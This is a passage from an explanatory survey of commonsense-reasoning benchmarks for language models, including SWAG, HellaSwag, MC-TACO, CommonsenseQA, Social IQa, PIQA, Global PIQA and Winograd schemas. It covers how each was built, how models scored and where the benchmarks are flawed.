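The 55% is based on only twenty stories and could change considerably with a larger sample. Still, it is a reason not to assume that ROCStories presents events in chronological order. A model that picks the right fifth sentence has found a fitting end to the story as told, which may not be the event that happened last.

### SWAG and adversarial filtering

Story Cloze is expensive to build because people write every wrong ending. Their writing also has stylistic habits that a model can learn to recognize. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) instead generated the wrong endings by machine and kept the ones that were hardest to recognize.

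SWAG stands for Situations With Adversarial Generations. The contexts come from captions of YouTube clips and films, and the right ending is normally the next caption. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In the distractors, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, smiles with someone as the music plays, or is in the crowd watching the dancers.

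The selection method is adversarial filtering. It needs a generator, which writes endings, and a discriminator, a model trained to tell real endings from generated ones. For SWAG it worked as follows:

1. The generator writes 1,023 different endings for each context. Nine of them serve as the current distractors.
2. The program splits the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains the discriminator on the larger part.
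3. In the smaller part, it looks for easy distractors, meaning those that the discriminator scores below the real ending. It replaces two of them per context with unused endings that get higher scores.
4. It makes a new random split and repeats the process until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.

Suppose the discriminator gives a real ending a score of 0.8 and a distractor 0.1. The distractor is easy, so an unused ending with a score of 0.6 can replace it. The discriminator still scores the real ending higher, but by a smaller margin. After many rounds with fresh splits, few cues remain for distinguishing real endings from distractors. In SWAG, the discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

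Each round splits the contexts into training and test items at random, because a fixed split might only produce endings that one particular trained model gets wrong. Reshuffling makes the whole collection hard for that type of model, however anyone later divides it.

Adversarial filtering cannot check that a distractor is wrong. It tends to keep generated endings that make perfect sense, because the discriminator misclassifies those too, so people have to review the results. For SWAG, workers saw the real ending among five generated ones, chose the best and second-best, and marked any gibberish. They judged a third of the generated endings likely, and preferred the real ending to all the others only 53.5% of the time. The team discarded generated endings that workers ranked best or called gibberish, and kept an item with the real ending as its answer only if workers ranked that ending first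 or second.

The finished benchmark has about 113,000 items and cost $23,000 in payments to workers. The best model of the time scored 59.2%. One person scored 82.8% on a sample of 100 items, and a majority vote of five people scored 88%.

### Why SWAG fell to BERT within months

BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG. To find out how, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested it on altered versions of the items. When they scrambled the words within each ending, accuracy fell by less than ten points, even though the endings no longer made sense. When they removed the context as well, BERT still scored 60.4%, higher than the best earlier model's score on intact items. For most items, then, the vocabulary of the endings was enough to distinguish human writing from machine writing.

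SWAG's weak point was the fairly small language model that generated its endings. The discriminators that filtered them used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering on endings from the same generator, with BERT as the discriminator. BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because too few of the available endings could fool it. With endings from GPT, an early OpenAI model, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

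These results are good evidence that BERT mostly learned SWAG's quirks during fine-tuning, but fine-tuning isn't the whole explanation. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), a different team from the one that made MC-TACO, tested models without fine-tuning. They scored each ending by the average log-probability of the words in the passage. The larger BERT model reached 68.3% on SWAG, well above chance. It may have had some relevant knowledge before fine-tuning, but clumsy machine-written sentences also tend to be improbable, so the same weakness in SWAG may have raised this score too.

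### What HellaSwag changed

HellaSwag, published in 2019, keeps SWAG's format but changes how the distractors are made and where the text comes from. GPT generates the distractors, and BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, is the discriminator. Zellers and colleagues dropped the film captions, kept the captions of YouTube clips and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles.

The longer WikiHow passages helped because a generator is more likely to produce nonsense as it writes more, and people detect nonsense more readily than BERT did. With three-sentence endings, however, BERT also detected enough of it to get about 50% right after filtering. Its accuracy fell to about 40% with two-sentence endings and 35% with one-sentence endings. The team chose two sentences and called this a "Goldilocks zone", where the text is long enough for people to see the mistakes but too short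 for BERT to catch most of them.

The endings of the clip captions average 13 tokens, compared with 41 for WikiHow. After filtering, people could pick the real caption ending only 60% of the time. The team then ran several rounds of human review, replacing any generated ending that people found realistic, and human accuracy rose to 94%. On WikiHow, people scored 93.5% before any such review. The final benchmark has 70,000 items, 45,000 of them from WikiHow.

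One caption item describes a glowing carved pumpkin and then carving supplies. In the right ending, a woman cuts the top off the pumpkin and empties out the seeds. In the distractors, she carves along traced lines, tapes the top shut while still carving, or dumps the pieces in a bin. People can choose the right ending because they know that opening the pumpkin comes first. But a model could choose it on grammar alone, because the right ending begins with "A woman", while all three distractors begin with "she" even though the context hasn't mentioned a woman.

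In the original HellaSwag results, people scored 95.6% by majority vote and the best model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%. It scored 45.0% on kinds of activity missing from its training items. A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, which supports the view that what it had learned was specific to SWAG.

| Model | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Best model before BERT, fine-tuned | 59.2% | 33.3% |
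| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | over 86% | 47.3% |
| GPT, no fine-tuning | 60.3% | 26.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, no fine-tuning | 76.1% | 50.0% |
| People, majority vote of five | 88% | 95.6% |

The figures without fine-tuning are from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, who used only the caption items of HellaSwag. GPT's 26.1% is close to chance, which is unsurprising because GPT wrote the distractors and tends to assign high probability to its own sentences. If a model is tested on a benchmark it helped build, a low score may partly reflect the fact that it wrote the wrong answers.

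Zellers and colleagues estimated that, unless methods improved, human-level accuracy would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics card of the time. The largest models have since come close to the human score. For that situation, the team advised building another benchmark in the same way, with the newest generator and discriminator. They recognized that this works only while generators often write nonsense. Current models seldom do so over two sentences, and if a distractor makes sense, the question has a second right answer.

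### MC-TACO: how long, how often and when

A model can often pick the next step of an activity without knowing whether the step takes a minute or a week. MC-TACO tests that kind of knowledge directly. Its questions fall into five groups:

| Kind of knowledge | What the question is about | Questions | Average number of candidate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | How long an event takes | 440 | 9.4 |
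| Frequency | How often it happens | 433 | 8.5 |
| Typical time | When it happens | 371 | 6.8 |
| Order | What comes before or after it | 370 | 5.4 |
| Stationarity | Whether a state lasts | 279 | 3.1 |

Zhou and colleagues showed crowd workers sentences from an existing reading test and asked them to write questions that no word or phrase in the sentence would answer. Two more workers checked each question and added answers, so that each question had three right answers and two wrong ones. A program then varied these answers by changing phrases such as "1 day" to "10 days" and "once a week" to "twice a month", using BERT to fill in masked words, and taking similar phrases from a pool of 60,000 events. Four workers labelled every candidate as likely or unlikely, and the team kept only those on which all four agreed. This left 13,225 pairs of a question and a candidate answer.

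Since several answers can be right, the model has to determine where the plausible range ends. In the item about the chairman's speech, BERT connected speaking with minutes and hours but failed to separate one hour from nine. Zhou and colleagues concluded that it evaluated each phrase separately instead of estimating a length of time. Converting all durations to their most natural unit, so that "30 months" became "2.5 years", raised exact match (the share of questions with every candidate labelled correctly) only from 39.6% to 42.7%.

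Exact match is strict because one mislabeled candidate makes the whole question wrong. If a model labels each candidate correctly with probability p, independently of the rest, it gets a question with n candidates fully right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9, that is about 72% for a typical stationarity question and about 37% for a typical duration question. Exact-match scores for the five kinds of knowledge are therefore not comparable with each other.

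The human score of 75.8% exact match comes from one expert who answered 100 questions. With about seven candidate answers per question, this corresponds to agreeing with the answer key on roughly 96% of individual candidates.

Accuracy on individual candidates can be much higher than exact match. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, gave the MC-TACO candidates one at a time to Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, with three worked examples in the prompt. The model labelled 77.7% of the candidates correctly but made at least one mistake on 59.8% of the questions, so its exact match was about 40%. BERT scored about the same in 2019 (39.6%), though it had trained on the benchmark's development items.

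Having the model reason step by step raised the share of questions with a mistake to 63.4%. In Kim and Hwang's method, the model also answers altered questions, such as whether something had existed for centuries instead of for one year, and then reconsiders. This lowered the share only to 57.7%, although it helped much more on two tests of event order. Consistency about event order is partly a matter of logic, because answering "before" rules out "after". But knowing that something has not existed for centuries doesn't help much in judging whether it has existed for a year.

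Newer tests of duration don't necessarily have better answer keys. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 4,312 posts with pictures from X (formerly Twitter). The task is to judge whether the poster will stay in the tagged city for less than a day, for up to 30 days or for longer. The best model reached an F1 of 0.86, while the crowd workers' labels scored 0.37. This doesn't show that models understand such stays better than people do, because nobody checked how long the posters actually stayed. The answer key combines the judgements of crowd workers and four language models, three of which (Grok 4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were also tested. In the disagreements that the team reviewed and resolved, it sided with the models 269 times and with the workers 28 times.

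### Choosing between the three

An example shows how the three tests differ. Suppose a man bakes bread for the first time. A Story Cloze item would describe his afternoon in four sentences, and the model would choose the ending that better suits the story, perhaps between his proudly serving the loaf to his family and his throwing the oven away. A HellaSwag item would stop after he has kneaded the dough, and the model would pick the next step, such as covering the bowl and leaving the dough to rise. An MC-TACO item would be about how long the dough needs to rise, and "one hour" and "ninety minutes" would both be acceptable answers, but "twenty seconds" would not.

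Story Cloze is the closest match for a model that will write or summarize stories, provided that the user also checks how much the first three sentences improve the model's score. HellaSwag is suited to comparing small models on familiar activities. MC-TACO is needed for a model that will plan somebody's day. A high score on the other two is a poor substitute, because the model could correctly put the rising of dough before baking and still schedule the two steps a minute apart.

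## Testing relations between everyday concepts with CommonsenseQA

Unlike the benchmarks described so far, which start from an event, CommonsenseQA starts from a pair of concepts, such as a river and a waterfall, and tests everyday knowledge of how they are related. Talmor and colleagues took the pairs from ConceptNet, and much of what a CommonsenseQA score means depends on how they did so.

### ConceptNet

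ConceptNet is a network of words and phrases connected by labelled links. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) represents each link as a triple of a starting concept, a relation and an end concept, such as (dog, HasA, tail) or (car, UsedFor, driving). Talmor and colleagues cite another example, (gambler, CapableOf, lose money). Most relations, such as HasA, apply in only one direction, but a few, such as Synonym, apply in both.

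ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that the MIT Media Lab started in 1999 to collect everyday facts from the public. Version 5.5 had over 21 million links, 18.1 million of them from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Facts such as what a car is for come mostly from the original project and from online games in which players supply them. Many of the other links are vague. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2020) found that more than a million of four million randomly sampled links had the label RelatedTo.

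### From one river to three questions

Talmor and colleagues therefore dropped RelatedTo and similar catch-all relations, along with IsA, which other researchers had already studied heavily. That left 22 relations. After they removed long phrases, non-English words and pairs with nearly the same spelling, they had 236,208 triples. They built the questions as follows:

1. A program picks a source concept and three targets that have the same relation to it. For the source "river", the targets are "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", all with the relation AtLocation.
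2. A crowd worker sees the four concepts, but not the relation, and writes three questions. Each must mention the river and have just one of the targets as its answer. Holding up a cup to catch water singles out the waterfall. Standing where you can watch water fall without getting wet singles out the bridge. The third question, about someone crossing the river with wet feet and a dry body, has "valley" as its answer, which not everyone would guess.
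3. The worker adds a distractor from ConceptNet that has the same relation to the source. For the cup question, it is "pebble".
4. The worker makes up a last distractor, which should seem related to the question but be easy for people to reject. For the cup question, it is "mountain".

The three targets are meant to prevent a program from answering by simple association. Waterfalls, bridges and valleys are all associated with rivers, so a program that uses only which words tend to appear together has no good basis for choosing one of them. Workers also had to avoid words that would give the answer away, such as "open" when the answer is "door".

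This largely worked for the link between source and answer. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, counted how often each option appears with the source concept in a million Wikipedia articles. The right answer had the highest count in only 18.2% of items, slightly less than the 20% expected from guessing. When Talmor and colleagues replaced the difficult distractors with random ConceptNet entries, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%.

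Other words in the question can still give the answer away. One item asks what someone who laughs after a surprise has a good sense of. The answer is "humor", which anyone who knows the phrase "sense of humor" can supply without thinking about surprises. Talmor and colleagues found surface clues of this kind in 35 of 100 items they examined, and BERT-large got 77.7% of those right.

### Who wrote and checked the items

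Two other workers answered each question, and it stayed in the benchmark if at least one of them chose the intended answer. Of the 16,242 questions written, 12,247 remained. This rule is lenient, since two people guessing at random among five options would pass 1 − 0.8² = 36% of questions. Story Cloze, by comparison, required three raters to agree. Some of the remaining CommonsenseQA answers are open to dispute.

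Ten of the 122 people paid to write questions for CommonsenseQA wrote over 85% of them. A model fine-tuned on these questions may therefore learn the habits of those ten writers.

The released version has 12,102 questions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"* lists 9,741 for training, 1,221 for validation and 1,140 for testing. Talmor and colleagues kept the test answers private and scored submissions once every two weeks. Many published results therefore use the validation questions, or a test set that researchers set aside from the training questions. These results are not directly comparable with official test scores.

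### What the questions demand

Nearly half of the questions come from AtLocation, but not all of them are about places. The writers never saw the relation, so they could ask about any connection between the two concepts. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" comes from AtLocation but is about social convention. The table gives more examples, with questions shortened.

| ConceptNet relation | Share of questions | Example and answer | What the answer depends on |
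|---|---|---|---|
| AtLocation | 47.3% | Where a fox would be unwelcome: hen house | Foxes kill hens |
| Causes | 17.3% | The hoped-for result of seeing a play: being entertained | Why people go to the theatre |
| CapableOf | 9.4% | Why put flowers near dirty gym socks: smell good | One smell can mask another |
| Antonym | 8.5% | The kind of trip that makes up for a very bad flight: first class | How companies treat unhappy customers |
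| HasPrerequisite | 3.3% | What to do before a tilted drink spills: open mouth | The order of actions in drinking |

Talmor and colleagues also labelled 100 items by the skills a person would use to answer them, often more than one per item. Spatial knowledge came up in 41%, cause and effect in 23%, knowledge of parts in 23%, purposes in 18% and social conventions in 15%. With only 100 items, the 41% could be off by about ten points either way. These labels still describe the benchmark better than the list of relations does, and they are a reason not to treat accuracy on "Causes" questions as a measure of causal reasoning.

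### First results and the two ways of splitting the data

BERT-large scored 55.9% after fine-tuning, and GPT scored 45.5%. The early zero-shot method that turned questions into statements reached 26.1%, not far above chance. People scored 88.9%, based on the majority vote of five workers on 100 questions. With a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 94%.

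Talmor and colleagues divided the questions in two ways. The random split, which became the official one, assigns questions regardless of their source concept. The question concept split keeps all questions about a given source concept together, so a model tested on questions about rivers has not trained on any. BERT-large scored 63.6% on the question concept split, nearly eight points more than on the random split, even though the question concept split might seem harder.

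The likely reason is that the three questions in a set can be divided between the training and test data. Suppose the waterfall question is in the training set and the bridge question is in the test set. A model that has memorized "river" and "waterfall" as a pair will tend to choose "waterfall" in the bridge question, where it is a distractor. The question concept split avoids this problem. Overlap between training and test items therefore doesn't always inflate scores.

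Talmor and colleagues also estimated that BERT-large would reach roughly 75% accuracy with 100,000 training questions. Later models did better than that with fewer than 10,000, mostly because they had already learned more from ordinary text.

### Reaching the human figure

| System | Uses ConceptNet to answer | Official test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | No | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | No | 72.1% |
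| UnifiedQA, based on T5 | No | 79.1% |
| DEKCOR, several models voting | Yes | 83.3% |
| KEAR, one model | Yes | 86.1% |
| KEAR, 39 models voting | Yes | 89.4% |
| People, five voting | | 88.9% |

KEAR, from Microsoft, was the first system to pass the human figure. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*, gave a fine-tuned model some relevant facts to read along with each question. For every option, the system collects three kinds of text and adds them to the question:

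- **A ConceptNet triple.** If a link joins the question's concept to the option, the system uses it. Otherwise it takes one of the option's other links, with a preference for rare relations. It scores each link as its confidence × N / Nr, where N is the number of links the option has and Nr is how many of them share that relation. Among ten equally reliable links, the only PartOf link scores ten times its confidence, while each of five RelatedTo links scores twice its confidence.
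- **Dictionary definitions** of the question's concept and the option, from Wiktionary.
- **Ten similar questions** from training data, with their correct answers.

The model gives each option a score and picks the one with the highest. On the validation items, DeBERTaV3-large, one of the models, answered 84.6% correctly without added information. Adding definitions alone raised this to 85.1%, ConceptNet alone to 86.7%, training questions alone to 87.1%, and all three to 91.2%.

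The best single model scored five points lower on the official test than on the validation items. Xu and colleagues had used the validation items to pick the best training runs and to decide how many models should vote, so the validation scores were bound to be too high. KEAR's final score was half a point above the human score, a difference of about six questions out of 1,140. The human score is uncertain by several points, so "parity" is a fair description, but the result doesn't show that KEAR did better than people.

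### Whether retrieval hands over the answer

Although looking up facts is a reasonable way to answer questions, using ConceptNet gives a system an advantage on CommonsenseQA because the questions were built from it. A system can't identify the answer from ConceptNet alone, because three of the four distractors have the same relation to the source concept as the answer does. But the distractor that the worker made up often has no link to the source, so the system can discard it without understanding the question and choose among four options instead of five. Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* carries a warning about this, and Talmor and colleagues later stopped accepting entries that use ConceptNet.

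Both worked examples in Xu and colleagues' paper fit this pattern. One asks which treat a dog will enjoy, with the options "salad", "petted", "affection", "bone" and "lots of attention". ConceptNet has a Desires link from "dog" to every option except "salad". Xu and colleagues explain that ConceptNet rules out "salad" because dogs don't desire salads. A simpler explanation is that the link is missing because the worker made up that option.

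Before retrieval, DeBERTaV3-large was wrong on 15.4% of the validation items. If it chose the four distractors equally often, it picked the made-up one on about 3.9% of all items. Discarding that option would correct some of these errors, and retrieval from ConceptNet raised accuracy by 2.1 points. The whole gain could therefore have come from elimination, though this rough calculation doesn't prove that it did.

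Experiments with other systems strengthen the suspicion. Many teams had combined language models with graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a network, hoping that these would reason over chains of facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, replaced the graph neural network with a plain count of each type of link around the question and the option. On a test set taken from the training items, RoBERTa scored 68.7% on its own, 73.4% with the best earlier graph network and 74.1% with the count. A system can spot an option without links just by counting. But counting may also help in other ways, because a slightly more flexible counter improved results on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that does not come from ConceptNet.

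In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the facts in a knowledge graph have to make sense to help a model. They trained a model with the real ConceptNet and then corrupted every link. For example, "print is the opposite of handwritten" became "print does not desire handwritten". The real ConceptNet had raised accuracy from 53.4% to 57.2%. When a program chose false labels that would preserve accuracy, the model still scored 55.5%, keeping over half of the gain. But when the team swapped labels at random, the gain disappeared, although the same concepts were still linked. Evidently the labels affected accuracy, not just the presence of links, but they did not have to be true to help.

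KEAR's similar questions can also hint at the answer on the random split, because they can include the other two questions from the same set. If they show that "waterfall" and "valley" were the answers to two river questions, "bridge" is probably the answer to the third. Retrieval from CommonsenseQA's own training questions raised DeBERTaV3-large's accuracy from 84.6% to 87.0%. Some of that gain may come from related examples that help without giving away the answer, but it is hard to say how much.

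None of this affects a model that answers without looking anything up. If a system uses ConceptNet, its score should be reported in a separate column, with a chance level closer to 25% than 20%. The released data file also names each question's source concept, which a tester should leave out of the prompt.

### CommonsenseQA 2.0

When models had little room left to improve on the original test, *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) had people write new questions in a game against a RoBERTa model. A player sees a topic from ConceptNet, such as "playing card", and a phrase, such as "is capable of", and writes a yes-or-no question or a statement. One player wrote that a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese. The model answers, and the player marks the answer right or wrong.

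Players earn five points for beating the model, plus four for using the topic and four for using the phrase. They lose points if other people reject their question or disagree with their answer. The team retrained the model on the new questions five times so that old tricks for beating it would stop working.

The retraining made the questions harder for other models too. Unicorn, the best system tested, fell from 74% accuracy on early questions to 66% on later ones. Its accuracy rose to almost 70% after the team began notifying players about rejected questions, apparently because players took more care to avoid questions that other people might find too difficult. Some of the earlier difficulty may therefore have come from questions that people also found hard.

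Players wrote 144,682 questions, and the team kept 14,343. The team used a statistical model to weight the checkers' answers by their past reliability. Of the questions that passed this step in a trial, 92% had the right label, so the answer key probably contains errors.

The mix of relations changed considerably. Nearly half of the original questions came from the location relation, which is not among the phrases players received. The new phrases cover categories and parts (20.0% of questions), abilities (14.9%), causes and time order (11.1%), quantities such as "all" and "at least two" (10.7%), words such as "always" and "never" (10.1%) and comparisons of size (8.9%). The original has few questions about whether something is always true or only sometimes true.

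| System | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, five examples in the prompt | 52.9% |
| T5, fine-tuned | 67.8% |
| Unicorn, T5 with extra training on commonsense benchmarks | 70.2% |
| People, majority vote (on development items) | 94.1% |

After correcting for guessing, Unicorn's 70.2% corresponds to answering about 40% of the questions without guessing, and BERT-large's 55.9% on the original benchmark corresponds to about 45%. The new questions were therefore at least as hard for an 11-billion-parameter model in 2022 as the original ones had been for a much smaller model four years earlier.

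Part of this difficulty comes from obscure facts more than from common sense, since asking about something obscure is one way to beat a model. About a quarter of the questions in a sample of 110 required uncommon facts, such as whether Washington DC lies further south than Washington State. Unicorn scored 60.8% on such questions, and 83.3% when given five Google search results. On size comparisons, which people rarely write down, the search results raised its score only from 63.1% to 65.2%. A low total score could therefore reflect gaps in either kind of knowledge, so it helps to report a separate score for each.

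Talmor and colleagues also wrote small variations on 60 of the questions. For the false statement that a bird has three wings, they added the statements that a bird has wings and that it has only one wing. Unicorn answered 68.8% of all these questions correctly, but it got every question right in only 18.3% of the groups of related questions. With five or six questions per group, a model with the same overall accuracy but unrelated errors would get about 12% of the groups fully right, so Unicorn was only slightly more consistent than that.

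## Testing social, physical and pronoun judgements with Social IQa, PIQA and WinoGrande

CommonsenseQA has some questions about people and objects, but only where ConceptNet's links happened to prompt the question writers to ask them. Social IQa, PIQA and WinoGrande, all from 2019, cover these subjects directly.

### Social IQa

In one Social IQa item, Tracy accidentally presses up against Austin in a small elevator, and it is awkward. The question is why Tracy did this. The options are to get very close to Austin, to squeeze into the elevator and to get flirty with Austin. All three could explain the contact, but "accidentally" counts against flirting or wanting to be close, and people often press against each other in crowded elevators, so squeezing in is the best answer.

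The situations come from ATOMIC, a collection of 877,000 if-then inferences about everyday events (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018). For example, if one person compliments another, the other will probably return the compliment. Six of the nine types of inference concern the main person, including what that person needed beforehand, intended, felt and did next (*Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, 2022). The other three concern how everyone else reacts, what they do next and what happens to them.

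Sap and colleagues turned these inferences into items as follows:

1. A crowd worker rewrites an ATOMIC event, such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor", as a sentence with names. In the item about Alex, it becomes a sentence about spilled food.
2. A worker adds some detail to the sentence, adjusts a ready-made question such as what Alex will want to do next, and writes two right answers and two wrong ones.
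3. In a separate task, workers see the same situation with a different question, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand. They write two right answers to that question, for example that Alex got ready to eat.
4. A program combines one right answer to the original question with two of the four wrong ones. The answers to the other question count as wrong here.

Borrowing answers avoids the patterns, such as added negations, that give away answers written to be wrong. The writer of a borrowed answer meant it to be right, so it reads like a right answer and fits the situation. When Sap and colleagues measured emotional tone with a word list, the borrowed answers differed much less from the right ones than the deliberately wrong answers did. BERT-large's accuracy on the development items fell from 66.0% to 52.1% when the question was removed, as expected when some distractors are good answers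 to another question.

The drawback is that a good answer to one question may also be a fair answer to another. In one item, Jesse comes to Addison's house to walk the dog, and the question is what Jesse needed to do first. Jesse presumably had to get a key, but one of the distractors, feeding the dog, would also be sensible before a walk. To catch such cases, the team had three other workers answer every item and five more answer each development and test item. It kept only items with a majority answer.

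The nine ATOMIC types become six types of question, because Social IQa groups inferences about the main person with similar ones about other people.

| Question type | Share of items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What someone will want next | 29% | What will Kai want to do next? |
| Reactions | 21% | How would Robin feel afterwards? |
| Descriptions | 15% | How would you describe Alex? |
| Motives | 12% | Why did Sydney do this? |
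| Needs beforehand, and effects | 23% together | What does Remy need to do before this? |

Social IQa has 37,588 items, of which 33,410 are for training. In the original tests, people scored 84.4% on 900 test items, and BERT-large scored 64.5%. Some of BERT-large's errors came from mixing up the people involved. In one item, Aubrey, who is older and stronger, loses to Alex at arm wrestling, and the question asks how Alex would feel. The model chose an answer that suits Aubrey. The option that suits Alex is "boastful", though many winners would feel pleased without boasting. A benchmark about feelings will always have some items with debatable answers, which may be part of the reason that people score about ten points lower on Social IQa than on PIQA and WinoGrande.

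### PIQA

One PIQA item gives two ways to use a vacuum cleaner to find a small object lost on a carpet. Before turning it on, you cover the end with either a solid seal or a hair net. The hair net works because it stops the object but lets air through, while the seal would block the air too.

Bisk and colleagues first asked workers to think up tasks and tools unaided, and mostly got ordinary uses of things from the kitchen and garage. So they showed the workers projects from instructables.com, a website where people explain how to make and repair things, to remind them that everyday objects have less obvious uses. Each worker then wrote a goal, a solution that works, and a "trick", a similar solution that would fail. The instructions warned against silly tricks such as cooking with motor oil. Other workers checked the results, and the team removed items on which these checkers disagreed,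 including some that required expert knowledge of woodworking.

PIQA's workers often wrote the wrong solution by changing a detail of the correct one they had written, and about 60% of the pairs differ by only one or two words. Right and wrong solutions both average 21.3 words and share at least 85% of their vocabulary, so length and word choice offer little help in telling them apart.

Small differences between the solutions also make a model's errors easier to interpret. RoBERTa got about 90% right when the solutions differed by the word "spoon" but only 75% when they differed by "water", although water came up often in its training items. Unlike a spoon, which has a few obvious uses, water has many, and replacing it with milk or alcohol is fine in some of them and disastrous in others. On pairs that differed by "before", "after", "top" or "bottom", RoBERTa did little better than guessing.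 For example, when asked how to remove a strawberry's stem with a straw, it wrongly chose to push the straw in from the top.

PIQA has over 16,000 training items, about 2,000 for development and about 3,000 for testing. RoBERTa scored 77.1% on the test set, GPT 69.2% and BERT 66.8%. BERT's last place was to be expected, because Bisk and colleagues had used BERT to find and remove easy items. People scored 94.9% on the development items, but that score is based on the majority vote of workers who had already scored at least 90% on a qualifying test.

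Bisk and colleagues used the gap between people and models on PIQA to argue that learning about the world from language alone is limiting. They added that a later model might match people after heavy fine-tuning on similar data, but that this would miss the point because such knowledge should come from interacting with the world. Current models answer written questions of this kind nearly perfectly in English, so the difficulty of the questions no longer supports the argument. Only a test with real objects, such as vacuum cleaners and hair nets, could settle what a model can do with them.

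### Global PIQA

PIQA is in English only. *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025) extended the format to 141 language varieties with help from more than 350 contributors in over 65 countries. Most contributors were language-technology researchers working in their native languages.

The benchmark has two parts. The non-parallel part contains 100 two-option items in each of 136 language varieties, and contributors wrote nearly all of them directly in the language. The items cover topics such as Finnish saunas, Dutch bicycle maintenance and military service in Korea. The parallel part contains the same 103 four-option items in 131 varieties, with as few local references as possible. Two English speakers wrote these items, a program translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations.

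As with XCOPA, some items did not work in translation. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. Ekpeye, spoken in Nigeria, has no words for north, south, east and west, so its version lacks two items about directions.

Chang and colleagues classed 59.9% of the non-parallel items as culturally specific, for example because they mention a local dish, custom or saying, or because the answer varies by region. They admit that in many of these items the answer follows from the rest of the text without the local detail. The share that tests local knowledge must therefore be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

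The 2026 results cover 146 models. Some closed models average over 90% on both parts. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), averages 82.4% on the parallel part. It averages 88.1% on European languages and 60.5% on those of sub-Saharan Africa. It also averages 91.0% on high-resource languages, which have plenty of digital text and data, compared with 75.0% on low-resource ones. Closed models show the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, scores 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye, where guessing would give 25%.

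The next table shows the best score of any model in seven languages.

| Language | Parallel part (chance level 25%) | Non-parallel part (chance level 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 96% |
| Swahili | 98% | 90% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |

Chang and colleagues interpret the drops in Lingala and Malagasy as a sign that models handle these languages better than they handle questions about the cultures. After correction for guessing, the drop in Lingala is larger, with the share of items answered without guessing falling from about 89% to 44%. In Isoko, however, that share rises from about 47% to 92%. A model that does poorly on plain questions in Isoko is unlikely to do well on Isoko customs, so the local items in that language are probably easier. The team notes that difficulty varies considerably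 between languages in the non-parallel part, so it is safer to compare languages on the parallel part and use the non-parallel part to compare models within one language. Even then, 100 items leave a margin of error of about nine points around a score of 72%.

Human scores exist for only 12 of the varieties. Fifteen native speakers averaged 95.1% on items from the non-parallel part, so differences between models that score above that level mean little.

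### Winograd schemas

WinoGrande is a much larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. The best-known schema is this pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
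- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the version with "large" and to the suitcase in the version with "small". The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, and the model has to identify what "it" refers to.

Because the sentences are paired, a program cannot beat chance by using a clue that does not involve the changed word. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "suitcase" both times and be right once. A program that always picks the subject of the sentence, or picks "trophy" because that word appeared more often in its training text, will also be right half the time.

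Pairing does not help if the changed word gives the answer away, so Levesque added rules about which words to use. One rejected example says that the women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant, or because they were carcinogenic. Pills can't be pregnant, so no reasoning about the situation is necessary. In another, a racecar zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast, or so slow. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a program that counts words could answer correctly.

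These rules make schemas hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed about three an hour. Many promising ideas failed. In one, Tom's books are full of mistakes, and some of them are quite "foolish" or quite "worthless". "Them" refers to the mistakes if the last word is "foolish" and to the books if it is "worthless". The writers dropped this schema because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The version of the collection that most researchers use has only 273 sentences.

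The Winograd Schema Challenge held its only competition in 2016. The best of six systems scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems, which were taken mostly from books and, unlike Winograd schemas, did not come in pairs. Progress came from using language models to compare the probability of the sentence with each candidate in place of the pronoun. Fine-tuning the models on other pronoun problems then raised accuracy considerably, as these figures from Sakaguchi and colleagues show.

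| System | Accuracy on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|
| Search engine queries and rules, 2018 | 57.1% |
| Several language models combined, 2018 | 63.8% |
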